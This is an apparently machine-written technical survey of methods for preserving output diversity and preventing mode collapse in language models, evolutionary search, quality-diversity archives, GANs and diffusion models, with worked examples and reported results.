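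Reward-proportional sampling can give most of the probability to mediocre outcomes if there are many of them. Suppose a model can write one story with a reward of 0.91, three with 0.90 and a hundred with 0.50. The four good stories would receive only 7% of the probability. DARLING's reward would eliminate the stories with a reward of 0.50, as in the earlier example.

The first experiment used a grid on which a policy moves step by step and collects a reward where it stops. The two-dimensional grid has four equally good regions. GRPO ended in one of them, while inverse probability scaling covered all four and reduced the average error from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with 16 good regions, the error fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. All the methods in this test also had an entropy bonus, the simplest explicit diversity term, so that bonus alone was insufficient here. On the other grid,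 where 35 paths led to end point A and seven to B, the scaled version kept visiting both end points but settled on a few paths to each.

HypoSpace tests language models on problems for which a program can list every valid answer. One task asks for causal graphs that fit a set of experimental results, another for three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above, and a third for logical rules that fit observed traits. The table shows the percentage of valid answers each trained model found. FlowRL is a method discussed below.

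| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are the largest gains from any method in this section, but they depend on the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and floor on the causal task, and the best scored 43.9%. Groups of four reached only 17.6%, barely above GRPO. The researchers describe a clear trade-off between accurate frequency estimates and stable training, but the results do not follow a smooth pattern. With a floor of 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%.

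The method requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same outcome. If every story in a group is worded differently and counts as its own outcome, all frequencies are equal and the scaling has no real effect. A classifier could group stories by plot, but training would then depend on the classifier's output, as it does in DARLING.

Molecules are easier to compare. Inverse probability scaling increased the number of unique molecules with a reward above 0.80 from 5,695 to 7,371 on the SYNTH task, and from 1 to 1,478 on ALL-AMIDE. GX-Chen and colleagues used reward functions from the same source with the same two names, but in their tests REINVENT alone found 5,433 such molecules on ALL-AMIDE. The set-ups must therefore differ, so the results cannot be used to rank MARA against inverse probability scaling. The gain on ALL-AMIDE is also hard to interpret because the baseline was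 only one molecule.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, also aim to sample outcomes in proportion to reward. They build an output step by step and treat probability like a flow of water. The flow into each intermediate state equals the flow out of it, and each end point receives a flow equal to its reward. Suppose A and B each have a reward of 1. Two units then leave the starting point. The 35 paths to A share one unit and the seven paths to B share the other, so a policy that follows the flow reaches A and B equally often.

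This corrects for the number of paths to an output, but a language model writes words in order, so each text has only one path. A plot with many good wordings would still receive more probability than a plot with few.

FlowRL applies the idea to language models. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), it learns to estimate the constant that normalises the target distribution, then moves the policy towards that target by minimising reverse KL. The target is proportional to the exponential of a constant multiple of the reward, rather than to the reward itself.

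In Sinha and colleagues' two-dimensional grid test, FlowRL collapsed onto one of the four good regions, as GRPO did. FlowRL's target would give all four the same probability, so the failure must have occurred in training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes FlowRL's weakness to reverse KL, but GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a flexible policy can match a target with many peaks under either forward or reverse KL. Another possible cause is that one region gained a lead by chance early in training. Both sets of comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, who may have tuned their own more carefully.

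### Changing how the policy matches its target

The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), applies a target to each sampled group instead of to all possible answers. For answer i, the target share is

pᵢ = exp( rᵢ/T ) / Σ exp( rⱼ/T )

where T is a constant that controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. The policy's share, qᵢ, has the same form, with the answer's average log-probability per token in place of rᵢ/T. DMPO adds the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² to the GRPO loss, the quantity that training makes small. Two answers with equal rewards then incur a cost if the policy finds one of them more predictable than the other.

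Contrary to the paper's argument, a strong enough matching term would not necessarily make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r/T), because q is computed from the average log-probability per token. If two 400-token answers differ by 0.1 in that average, the odds between them under q are about 1.1 to 1, while their actual odds under the policy are exp(40), or about 2 × 10^17 to 1. DMPO also gives a target share to each answer rather than each mode, so six algebraic solutions get six shares and one geometric solution gets one.

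The experiments used optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The table gives results for puzzles shown as images. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. GRPO with a pass@k reward rewards the model when at least one answer in a group succeeds. It is the closest thing to a diversity reward in this comparison.

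| Method | Valid solutions (%) | Quality ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7 | 38.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 56.4 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 58.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with a pass@k reward | 62.7 | 34.8 |
| DMPO | 61.9 | 43.1 |

DMPO also averaged 44.5% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. The paper takes these better solutions as a sign of wider exploration, but the results do not measure how many different solutions a model gives to one problem. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, so its advantage may come from something other than variety, although the paper interprets the lower entropy as "structured diversity". DMPO requires exact, automatic rewards, and the paper leaves open-ended tasks such as writing stories to future work.

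Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use forward KL to preserve what a model can already do. Before training, their method, DPH-RL, has the reference model attempt every problem several times. On problems that the reference model often fails, the policy trains on reward alone. On problems that the reference model nearly always solves, the policy receives no reward and is penalised only for moving away from the reference model. One version measures this movement with forward KL and another with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a more symmetrical measure.

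Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so the penalty can use answers stored before training. Minimising it amounts to imitating those answers. The stored set holds only one answer per problem, so it never includes two methods for the same problem, and any variety has to carry over from other problems.

The paper credits forward KL's tendency to cover every mode. But where the KL term is the only objective, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, which is the reference model. Removing the reward from mastered problems may therefore matter as much as the direction of the KL. In the paper's tests on mathematics and database queries, DPH-RL outperformed GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Models trained with reverse KL or no KL penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. The method depends on the reference model already being varied, so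 it would preserve little variety in a model like Olmo 3 Think.

### Keeping variety during supervised fine-tuning

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to preserve variety during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which the Think models' outputs lost the most variety. They do this by separating what an answer is about from how the model writes it.

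One method places short tags, such as topic, location and names, before each passage of the text used in initial training. The model learns to predict the tags and then the passage. The example answers in fine-tuning have tags too, but the training loss excludes nearly all of those tags. The model therefore learns how to answer for a given set of tags without learning to reproduce the narrower range of tags in the fine-tuning data. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes tags and then an answer that fits them.

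The researchers trained three models from scratch. For stories that begin "Once upon a time", a language model labelled eight features, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The table shows the average entropy of those labels, where higher values mean more variety.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
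| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Fine-tuning with tags, answers written without them | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Tags prevented 85% of the loss in the largest model, but 73% and 56% in the smaller ones. The paper highlights the 85% figure. With tags, average accuracy on nine general tests stayed within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning.

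A developer could not easily add this method to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues used tags only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, about 40% of the way from the score for ordinary fine-tuning to the score for the full method. Someone also has to choose tags that describe the differences worth keeping. The experiments stop at supervised fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning could narrow the range of tags again if some of them led to higher-scoring answers.

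Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary fine-tuning. They ask whether a model is as varied as the people it imitates. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match:

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

If people choose evenly among five options, their C is 0.2. A model that gives one option 60% and the other four 10% each has a C of 0.4. The collision ratio is the model's C divided by the human C. Here it is 2, so the model has half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people are.

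The researchers fine-tuned four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning on one survey raised its ratio to 2.22. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, compared by code structure, two models began more varied than human programmers and two began less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

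A collision ratio of 1 does not guarantee the right answers, since a model could be as varied as people while favouring different options. On the surveys, however, the typical share of probability on the wrong options also fell, from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. Skobelev and colleagues prove a general limit on the gap in collision probability:

| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL( p ‖ q )

where p is the human distribution and q the model's. A KL of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1. The limit is useful for multiple-choice answers but not for most long texts, whose total KL can easily exceed 1. The gap can never be larger than 1 anyway.

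Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied, but a controlled experiment in their paper reconciles this with the other study. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics, and ordinary fine-tuning produced variety in line with the data. Survey answers from thousands of people contain the variety the model is meant to learn, while example answers written by a couple of models may not. Fine-tuning can therefore replace a diversity term if a developer has enough examples from a suitably varied source.

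### Asking for several answers

Prompting requires no training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several answers together with a probability for each. An application can then choose among them at random. The method might help because a model may be better at stating a varied distribution than at producing one over repeated calls, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests.

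Zhang and colleagues also propose typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse. As Skobelev and colleagues summarise it, human raters tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicts those ratings perfectly would learn the same preference.

The formula for the target distribution shows how much this could matter. Suppose the learned reward equals an answer's true quality plus a · log π_ref(y), where a measures the strength of the bias. The target is then

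π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^( 1 + a/β ) · exp( quality(y)/β )

If a equals β, the exponent is 2, and odds of 100 to 1 between two equally good answers become 10,000 to 1. For answers above its threshold, MARA subtracts β · log π_ref(y), which reduces the exponent to zero. But it cannot completely undo the bias, because the biased reward still determines which answers reach the threshold.

Springer and colleagues tested two related kinds of prompt that did not use stated probabilities, on released Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. One asked for ideas first and then for a story based on them. The other asked for several varied stories in the same conversation. Both increased variety, the second more than the first, but the models' outputs remained less varied than those of their base versions.

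Prompting also depends on someone knowing when variety is appropriate. Jain and colleagues found that asking for different answers to a factual question can produce wrong ones.

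## Novelty search and archives of different solutions

A reward computed within a group of answers compares each answer only with others written at the same step, so a kind of answer that disappears and returns much later counts as new again. Evolutionary algorithms can avoid this by keeping a record of what they have tried. These algorithms hold a population of candidate solutions, select some as parents, and test slightly altered copies of them. They normally select parents by fitness, a score for progress towards a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) instead rewarded candidates only for being different from earlier ones, a method they call novelty search.

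### How novelty search works

Novelty search repeats four steps:

1. Run each new candidate and describe what it did with a few numbers, the behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Measure how far this descriptor lies from those of the other candidates in the population and the archive, and average the k smallest distances.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if the average is above a threshold.
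4. Select the candidates with the highest averages as parents, alter copies of them, and return to the first step.

The average in the second step is the candidate's novelty:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist( x, μᵢ )

where the sum covers the k nearest neighbours of x, μ₁ to μₖ. Suppose k is 2 and three robots have stopped 4, 4 and 5 metres along a corridor. A fourth robot that also stops at 5 metres has neighbours 0 and 1 metre away, so its novelty is 0.5. If it stops at 9 metres instead, its novelty is 4.5. Once two robots have stopped at 9 metres, a third earns nothing by stopping there.

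The reward for a behaviour falls as candidates repeat it, and the archive keeps the reward low after the population has moved on to other behaviours. The algorithm checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only so that it can stop when one does.

### Deception

A problem is deceptive when improving the score leads to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer has to push their fingers further in before they can get them out, even though pulling is the more direct route.

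The mazes have dead ends that run close to the goal. Selecting robots for closeness to the goal keeps one that stops in a dead end and discards one that has started along the real route, which first leads away from the goal. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end once several have stopped there.

A small neural network controlled each robot, using the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved these networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting parents and kept all other settings the same. Each run tested up to 250,000 candidates.

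| Basis for selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 candidates on average and selection for closeness needed 56,334. On the hard maze, selection for closeness did no better than selecting parents at random. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which walked significantly further with controllers from novelty search than with those from goal-directed search. Novelty search at first rewards the robot for falling over in new ways, but these eventually run out and the robot has to take a step to do anything new.

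Both experiments used variety to find one good solution. Giving users many good solutions is a different aim, though an archive can serve both.

### Dependence on the behaviour descriptor

The maze suits novelty search unusually well. The goal is a place, the descriptor is the place where the robot stops, and the outer walls limit how many such places exist. A search that keeps reaching new places will probably reach the goal eventually.

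When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. Selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different. Once outside the maze, a robot can count as novel by wandering in a slightly different direction, without learning to avoid walls. A later section discusses a similar problem with agents drawn to random noise.

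A longer descriptor did not cause the same trouble. In one test, the descriptor recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run, which gave 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the enclosed maze without a significant loss of speed. Lehman and Stanley suggest that NEAT helps here, since its early networks are too simple for most kinds of erratic behaviour. They also tested coarser descriptors by dividing the maze into squares and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. With a four-by-four grid, it needed 117,107 candidates on average, about three times as many as with exact positions.

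Performance dropped much more when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, with the search solving the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and a robot on the real route can be equally far from the goal, so this descriptor treats them as the same and the second gets no reward for being different. The number of features in a descriptor therefore seems to matter less than whether it separates useful intermediate steps from useless ones. Choosing such a descriptor requires some knowledge of the problem.

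Novelty alone also lost its advantage over fitness when Cuccu and Gomez tried it on a task with a much larger space of possible solutions. They also examined how novelty could help a search based on fitness to stay varied and perform better. One simple way to combine the two is a weighted score:

(1 − w) · fitness + w · novelty

This mixture resembles the diversity terms in earlier sections, and it again requires someone to choose a weight.

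### MAP-Elites

An archive can instead keep good solutions of different kinds without a weight to balance quality against diversity. MAP-Elites, the best-known such method, divides the possible behaviours into cells and looks for the best solution in each (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). Researchers call the wider family of methods quality-diversity search.

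For robots, the user might choose height and weight as the features that matter, divide each into ranges, and use speed as the score. One cell would then hold the fastest tall, heavy robot found so far, and another the fastest short, light one. The algorithm starts by generating random robots and placing each in its cell. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of the robot in it.
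2. Measure the new robot's speed, height and weight.
3. Put it in the cell for that height and weight if the cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise discard it.

A new robot can change only one cell, either by filling it or by raising its score, so the number of filled cells and the best score in each cell never fall. Researchers often add up the scores in all the filled cells and call the total the QD-score. *GAE* (2026), which describes a system for scientific discovery, points out that the QD-score never decreases under this rule. That holds if no score is negative, since filling an empty cell with a negative score would lower the total.

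A weighted bonus gives no such guarantee. Suppose an algorithm keeps a limited number of robots, ranked by speed + α · difference. A wheeled robot has a speed of 0.9 and a difference score of 0.2, and a walking robot has a speed of 0.3 and a difference score of 1. With α at 0.5, the wheeled robot scores 1.0 and the walking robot 0.8, so the walking robot is removed first. With α at 1, the walking robot ranks higher, with 1.3 to the wheeled robot's 1.1. But if the wheeled robots later reach a speed of 1.5, they score 1.7 and the walking robot could again be removed. If speed has no upper limit, no fixed weight can guarantee that the walking robot is kept. In MAP-Elites, the two robots never compete as long as the descriptor places them in different cells.

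Clune had faced the problem of how heavily to weight a term in the objective in earlier work with other colleagues on soft robots, which rarely used a stiff material similar to bone. Rewarding the use of bone might have made the search use too much of it, and nobody knew in advance how much would be useful. MAP-Elites can treat the amount of bone as a feature and look for the best robot at every level.

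Parent selection also protects variety because every filled cell is equally likely to supply a parent, however poor its solution. In Sinha and colleagues' equation, by contrast, a common outcome receives larger updates because the policy samples it more often.

The guarantee covers kinds of solution, not individual solutions. If two very different designs have the same height and weight, the archive keeps only the faster one. The guarantee also assumes that repeated tests give the same score; otherwise, a lucky result could let a weak candidate replace a better one. An archive can also hold poor solutions. In the earlier story example, DARLING's reward eliminated a story worth 0.50, but MAP-Elites would keep it if nothing better had reached its cell.

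Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The features were the length of a network's connections and how far it divided into separate modules. They ran MAP-Elites 20 times, and did the same for evolution that selected only for accuracy, random sampling, and an earlier method that combines novelty with competition among neighbours. MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better solutions. Its best single networks were also better than those from evolution for accuracy alone. The ancestors of these networks had often crossed several distant regions of the map, which suggests that an unremarkable solution of one kind can lead to a good solution of another. Mouret and Clune describe the data as preliminary, and the task was already known to be deceptive, which favours methods that seek variety.

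MAP-Elites also avoids a weakness of novelty search, whose population can leave one area for another and later come back. Mouret and Clune say the archive in the earlier combined method limits this cycling but does not eliminate it. MAP-Elites has no separate population, so it keeps searching from every filled cell at once.

The main practical difficulty is that the number of cells grows rapidly as features are added. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations and argue that the best solutions in different cells probably share much of their underlying design. Using those similarities can speed up the search. The similarities also mean that a full grid of behaviours may contain many variations on one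 design, which could disappoint someone looking for new designs.

### Solving deceptive problems without measuring variety

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, question whether a search needs a behaviour descriptor. They split the goal into many smaller goals and choose parents by lexicase selection. To choose each parent, this method puts the smaller goals in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first. If several remain, it compares them on the second, and so on until one is left.

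One of their tasks is the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. A path that visits 63 squares may look nearly finished, but the complete tour could be quite different, so the problem is deceptive. Suppose the board has two halves and three candidates cover the following numbers of squares:

| Candidate | Left half | Right half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 35 |
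| B | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Selection by total always picks C. Lexicase selection picks A if the left half comes first and B if the right half does, so both specialists remain parents without anyone measuring how much they differ. C never becomes a parent here, which is a disadvantage when an all-round candidate is the better starting point.

Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same number of evaluations. Lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites when the chessboard was divided into 16 or 64 regions. In a deceptive maze, both methods reached the goal, but lexicase selection reached it sooner. Only the version with a single, undivided objective failed to reach it. Lexicase selection also had the higher QD-score on both tasks, although MAP-Elites is designed to raise that score.

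The regions of a board or maze give much the same information as the end positions that MAP-Elites used as its descriptor, so the researchers had in effect told lexicase selection which differences might matter. They therefore also tried dividing the maze task by time, with a separate goal for each part of the robot's run. This worked about as well in the deceptive maze. In another maze, where the robot had to reach many different places using little energy, the results depended on how they divided the goal. Dividing it by region gave a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites, but Boldi and colleagues warn that lexicase selection may explore the features of interest poorly if the division is unrelated to them.

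A search can therefore escape a dead end without an explicit diversity term, as long as something else preserves different candidates. If a user wants variety in particular features, the method still has to include those features somewhere. The approach also needs a goal that can be divided into parts, which is easier when planning a route than when writing a story.

### A language model as the judge of quality and kind

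It is hard to write a program that measures how romantic a story is, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model instead. Its method, QDAIF, follows MAP-Elites but makes new texts by giving a language model a few existing ones and asking for another. It then gives a second model a yes-or-no question about each text's quality and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Similar questions about the text's tone, genre or ending determine its cell in the archive.

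The researchers tested QDAIF on opinions about eating vegetables and on stories about a spy and a politician. The stories ranged from romance to horror and from happy to tragic endings. One comparison method always used the same handwritten examples as its prompt. Another kept the 100 texts with the highest quality scores and built new prompts from those, so it resembled QDAIF without the part that preserves variety. Each method produced 2,000 texts in each of five runs.

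QDAIF had a significantly higher QD-score than every alternative by the language model's own judgements. The researchers and some of their colleagues then judged a selection of texts without knowing which method had produced them. Their version of the QD-score adds up the quality ratings they gave to the different kinds of text they recognised in a set.

| Method | Human QD-score | Human quality rating |
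|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |

Preserving variety improved both measures compared with searching for quality alone. But QDAIF did about as well as the fixed examples, which involve no search, and people rated the fixed-example texts slightly higher for quality. The researchers had chosen those examples to cover different kinds of text, so the prompt already supplied much of the variety. The study was small and used texts from only one run of each method.

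The judge may be part of the problem. Its quality scores mostly agreed with people's, but less so among texts it scored between 0.995 and 1. The paper suggests that the search may have found phrasing that earned high scores without improving the text. MAP-Elites could make this worse, because a text with an inflated score stays in its cell until a higher-scoring text replaces it.

The choice of features caused a separate failure. When the researchers asked for stories that ranged from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. An archive can contain many different heroes while its stories lack something nearly any writer would include. The paper suggests asking a language model which features people would care about, though the choice would then depend on the model's judgement of what is interesting.

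In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems in five genres and five tones, which gives 25 cells. With quality rated from 1 to 10, the highest possible QD-score was 250. QDAIF reached 130 after 200 poems. Asking for 200 poems without naming a genre or tone gave 76, and repeatedly rewriting one starting poem gave 99. QDAIF still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. Telling GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for when it rewrote a poem worked about as well as asking for a new poem with a randomly chosen genre and tone. If people can list the kinds they want and the model can write them on request, the archive may add little.

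### Archives in program search

Quality-diversity methods are also used in systems that search for computer programs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score the results. AlphaEvolve's code is closed. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's developers mention MAP-Elites and island-based populations as inspirations but give no further details.

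OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, shows how the two can work together. According to *GAE*, OpenEvolve picks a parent program and shows it to a language model along with some of the best programs found so far. The model then returns an edited or fully rewritten version. According to *ThetaEvolve*, the new program joins its parent's island, a group that evolves mostly on its own, and goes to a cell in that island's grid. It replaces the program already there only if it scores higher. Some programs occasionally move between islands, but this structure keeps one successful approach from taking over the whole population at once.

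*RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways to rank documents, uses the same arrangement because the search would soon stagnate if the system always altered the best program. Its grid sorts programs by code length and by edit distance from the other programs, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) also measures complexity by code length and diversity by edit distance.

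Both features describe a program's text, which is a poor guide to how it works. Renaming every variable increases the edit distance without changing the method, and a small edit can replace the method with a different one. The same program could also fall into different cells at different times, because the other programs keep changing. The variety that MAP-Elites guarantees is therefore rather superficial and unstable.

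The second of these systems offers even weaker protection. By default, its archive keeps only the ten best algorithms, so a better algorithm of another kind can displace an unusual one. The system also has five islands with room for 25 algorithms in total. When it picks an algorithm to develop further, it takes the best one on the current island 70% of the time.

*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the features, which can include how a program behaves or how long it takes to run. The system shows the language model several programs from the archive alongside the one to be changed, so the new version can use a method from a distant cell. When progress stalls, the system temporarily makes more of its choices at random. An island's best program never moves to another island, which keeps the islands from all converging on it.

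CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine mathematical problems. When CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve used the same language model and budget, CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of an archive, because OpenEvolve has one too. Assumpção and colleagues also removed parts of CodeEvolve in turn and concluded that the best results depend on how the parts interact, and that no single part is sufficient. Their conclusion is plausible, because an archive can't help much if the system never draws on it for new prompts, but it doesn't show how much the archive contributes by itself.

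*ParEVO* (2026) describes a system that writes fast parallel programs and includes a more direct test, in which the researchers switched off the system's MAP-Elites archive. According to the paper, the archive helped the full system find fast, working programs where simpler versions failed. However, the full system also uses a language model with extra training for this kind of code, so its lead over the simpler versions could come from the archive or from the training. A clean test would keep the model, the prompts and the number of attempts the same and remove only the archive.

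Even a clear gain in such a test would show only that the best program had improved, because these systems use variety to find that program. Someone who wants several different solutions would have to look in the archive, where the choice of features determines how different they are.

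## Diversity terms in image generators

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, the image generators from which the term "mode collapse" comes. Researchers tried several remedies for mode collapse, including an explicit diversity term. Newer image generators work differently, but they also lose variety when developers tune them for a reward. Some recent methods add a diversity term to that tuning.

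### How an adversarial network collapses

An adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The classifier, D, receives real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Both train on the same quantity:

V = E[ log D(real image) ] + E[ log( 1 − D( G(z) ) ) ]

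Updates to the classifier raise V, and updates to the generator lower it.

Suppose the generator produces the same convincing face for every z. The classifier sees one image at a time, and no single image reveals that the generator makes nothing else. The objective does discourage this repetition indirectly, because the best possible classifier would give an image x the score

D(x) = p_real(x) / [ p_real(x) + p_gen(x) ]

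where p_real and p_gen are its probabilities among real and generated images. If one type of face makes up 1% of the photographs and all of the generator's output, its score falls to about 0.01. The generator then has to change, but it can move all its output to a second face instead of spreading it over many. Once the classifier rejects the second face, the generator can move again, perhaps back to the first.

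### Showing the classifier several images

Minibatch discrimination, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016, tells the classifier how close each image is to the others in its batch. In simplified form, the extra information for image i is

o(xᵢ) = Σⱼ exp( −‖ fᵢ − fⱼ ‖ )

where fᵢ is a list of features that the classifier computes from the image. In a batch of 64 copies, every image has a sum of 64. If the images are all very different, each sum is close to 1. The classifier can then learn that high sums are a sign of generated images. Because it also sees batches of photographs, the real data determine how much variety the generator needs, and nobody has to choose a weight.

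*PacGAN* (2017) uses a simpler method. It joins n images, either all real or all generated, into one input, and the classifier labels the whole set as real or generated. The generator therefore has to match the joint distribution of n real images. *ComGAN* (2023), which compares the two approaches mathematically, notes that a larger n penalises mode collapse more heavily.

Researchers can test such remedies on stacked digits, where they know every mode in advance. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, so there are 1,000 possible combinations. A separate program reads the digits in the generated images and counts the combinations that appear. In PacGAN's tests, generators trained with packed inputs produced many more combinations than the same generators trained on single images.

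A calculation shows why packing helps. Suppose all 1,000 combinations are equally common in the real data. One generator leaves out 200 of them and makes the other 800 equally often. Another makes all 1,000, but half of them 40% less often than they occur in the real data and half 40% more often. The table gives the highest accuracy any classifier could reach in telling each generator's outputs from real data.

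| Generator | Single images | Pairs of images |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out 200 combinations | 60% | 68% |
| Makes all 1,000 unevenly | 60% | 62% |

The two generators are equally easy to detect from single images, but the one that has lost modes is easier to detect from pairs, so it benefits more from changing.

### Paying for distance between images

The mode-seeking regulariser, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a diversity term in the sense used here. It adds a reward to the generator's objective for the ratio

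distance( G(z₁), G(z₂) ) / distance( z₁, z₂ )

If two different inputs produce the same image, the ratio is zero. The denominator gives extra weight to pairs of nearby inputs, which a collapsed generator tends to turn into the same image.

The ratio can favour a generator with fewer modes. Suppose z is a single number between 0 and 1, and the possible images form a line between two extremes. A generator that moves from one extreme to the other at a constant rate has a ratio of 1 for every pair. A generator that makes only the two extremes and switches between them at 0.5 averages about 1.39, because nearby inputs on either side of the switch have very high ratios. The classifier discourages this shortcut because it can learn that the extremes are too common. The choice of image distance also matters, because changes in brightness or background can increase the distance between pixels even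 when the subject stays the same.

### Estimating variety from duplicates

Nobody can list all the modes of a collection of faces. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?*, therefore estimated the number of distinct images from how often duplicates appear. They used the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator makes N images equally often, a sample of s images contains a duplicate with probability of about

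1 − exp( −s² / 2N )

The probability that a sample of s images contains a duplicate reaches one half when N, the number of distinct images the generator makes, is about 0.72 · s². If half of all samples of 1,000 images contain a duplicate, the generator makes roughly 720,000 distinct images.

Generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so a program picks out the most similar pairs in a sample and a person decides which are duplicates. If some images are more common than others, most duplicates come from the common ones, so the estimate describes the images that make up most of the output. The generator may also make many rare ones.

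Arora and Zhang found that several well-known adversarial networks produced fairly few distinct images. Arora and other colleagues had already proved that a classifier of limited size can fail to detect this lack of variety. Training can therefore appear to succeed even when the generator covers only a small part of the real distribution.

### How reward tuning narrows a diffusion model

Many newer image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. They start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. If each step includes a random choice, reinforcement learning can treat the steps much like the successive words a language model produces. A reward model such as PickScore, trained on people's choices between images, scores the finished image.

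Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how this tuning removes modes. If wₖ is the share of images in mode k and r̄ₖ is their average reward, the share changes at the rate

dwₖ/dt = wₖ · ( r̄ₖ − average reward of all images )

Even a tiny lead in reward is therefore eventually decisive, unless a KL penalty stops the process at the target distribution derived earlier.

The early denoising steps determine much of the variety among generated images. Liu and colleagues generated images that shared their first few steps and were then denoised separately. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in these early steps because its formula divides by the variance of the noise, which is highest then. DiverseGRPO removes that division for the first few steps, which strengthens the penalty, and drops the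 penalty from the later ones.

### Adding a bonus for unusual images

DiverseGRPO also adds a diversity term. It groups the images for each prompt by DreamSim distance, which comes from a model trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. An image then receives the bonus

√( N / n )

where N is the number of images for the prompt and n the number in its cluster. Suppose 16 images form clusters of 12, 3 and 1. The bonuses are 1.15, 2.31 and 4.00. The training program multiplies the bonus by 0.7 and adds it to the quality score.

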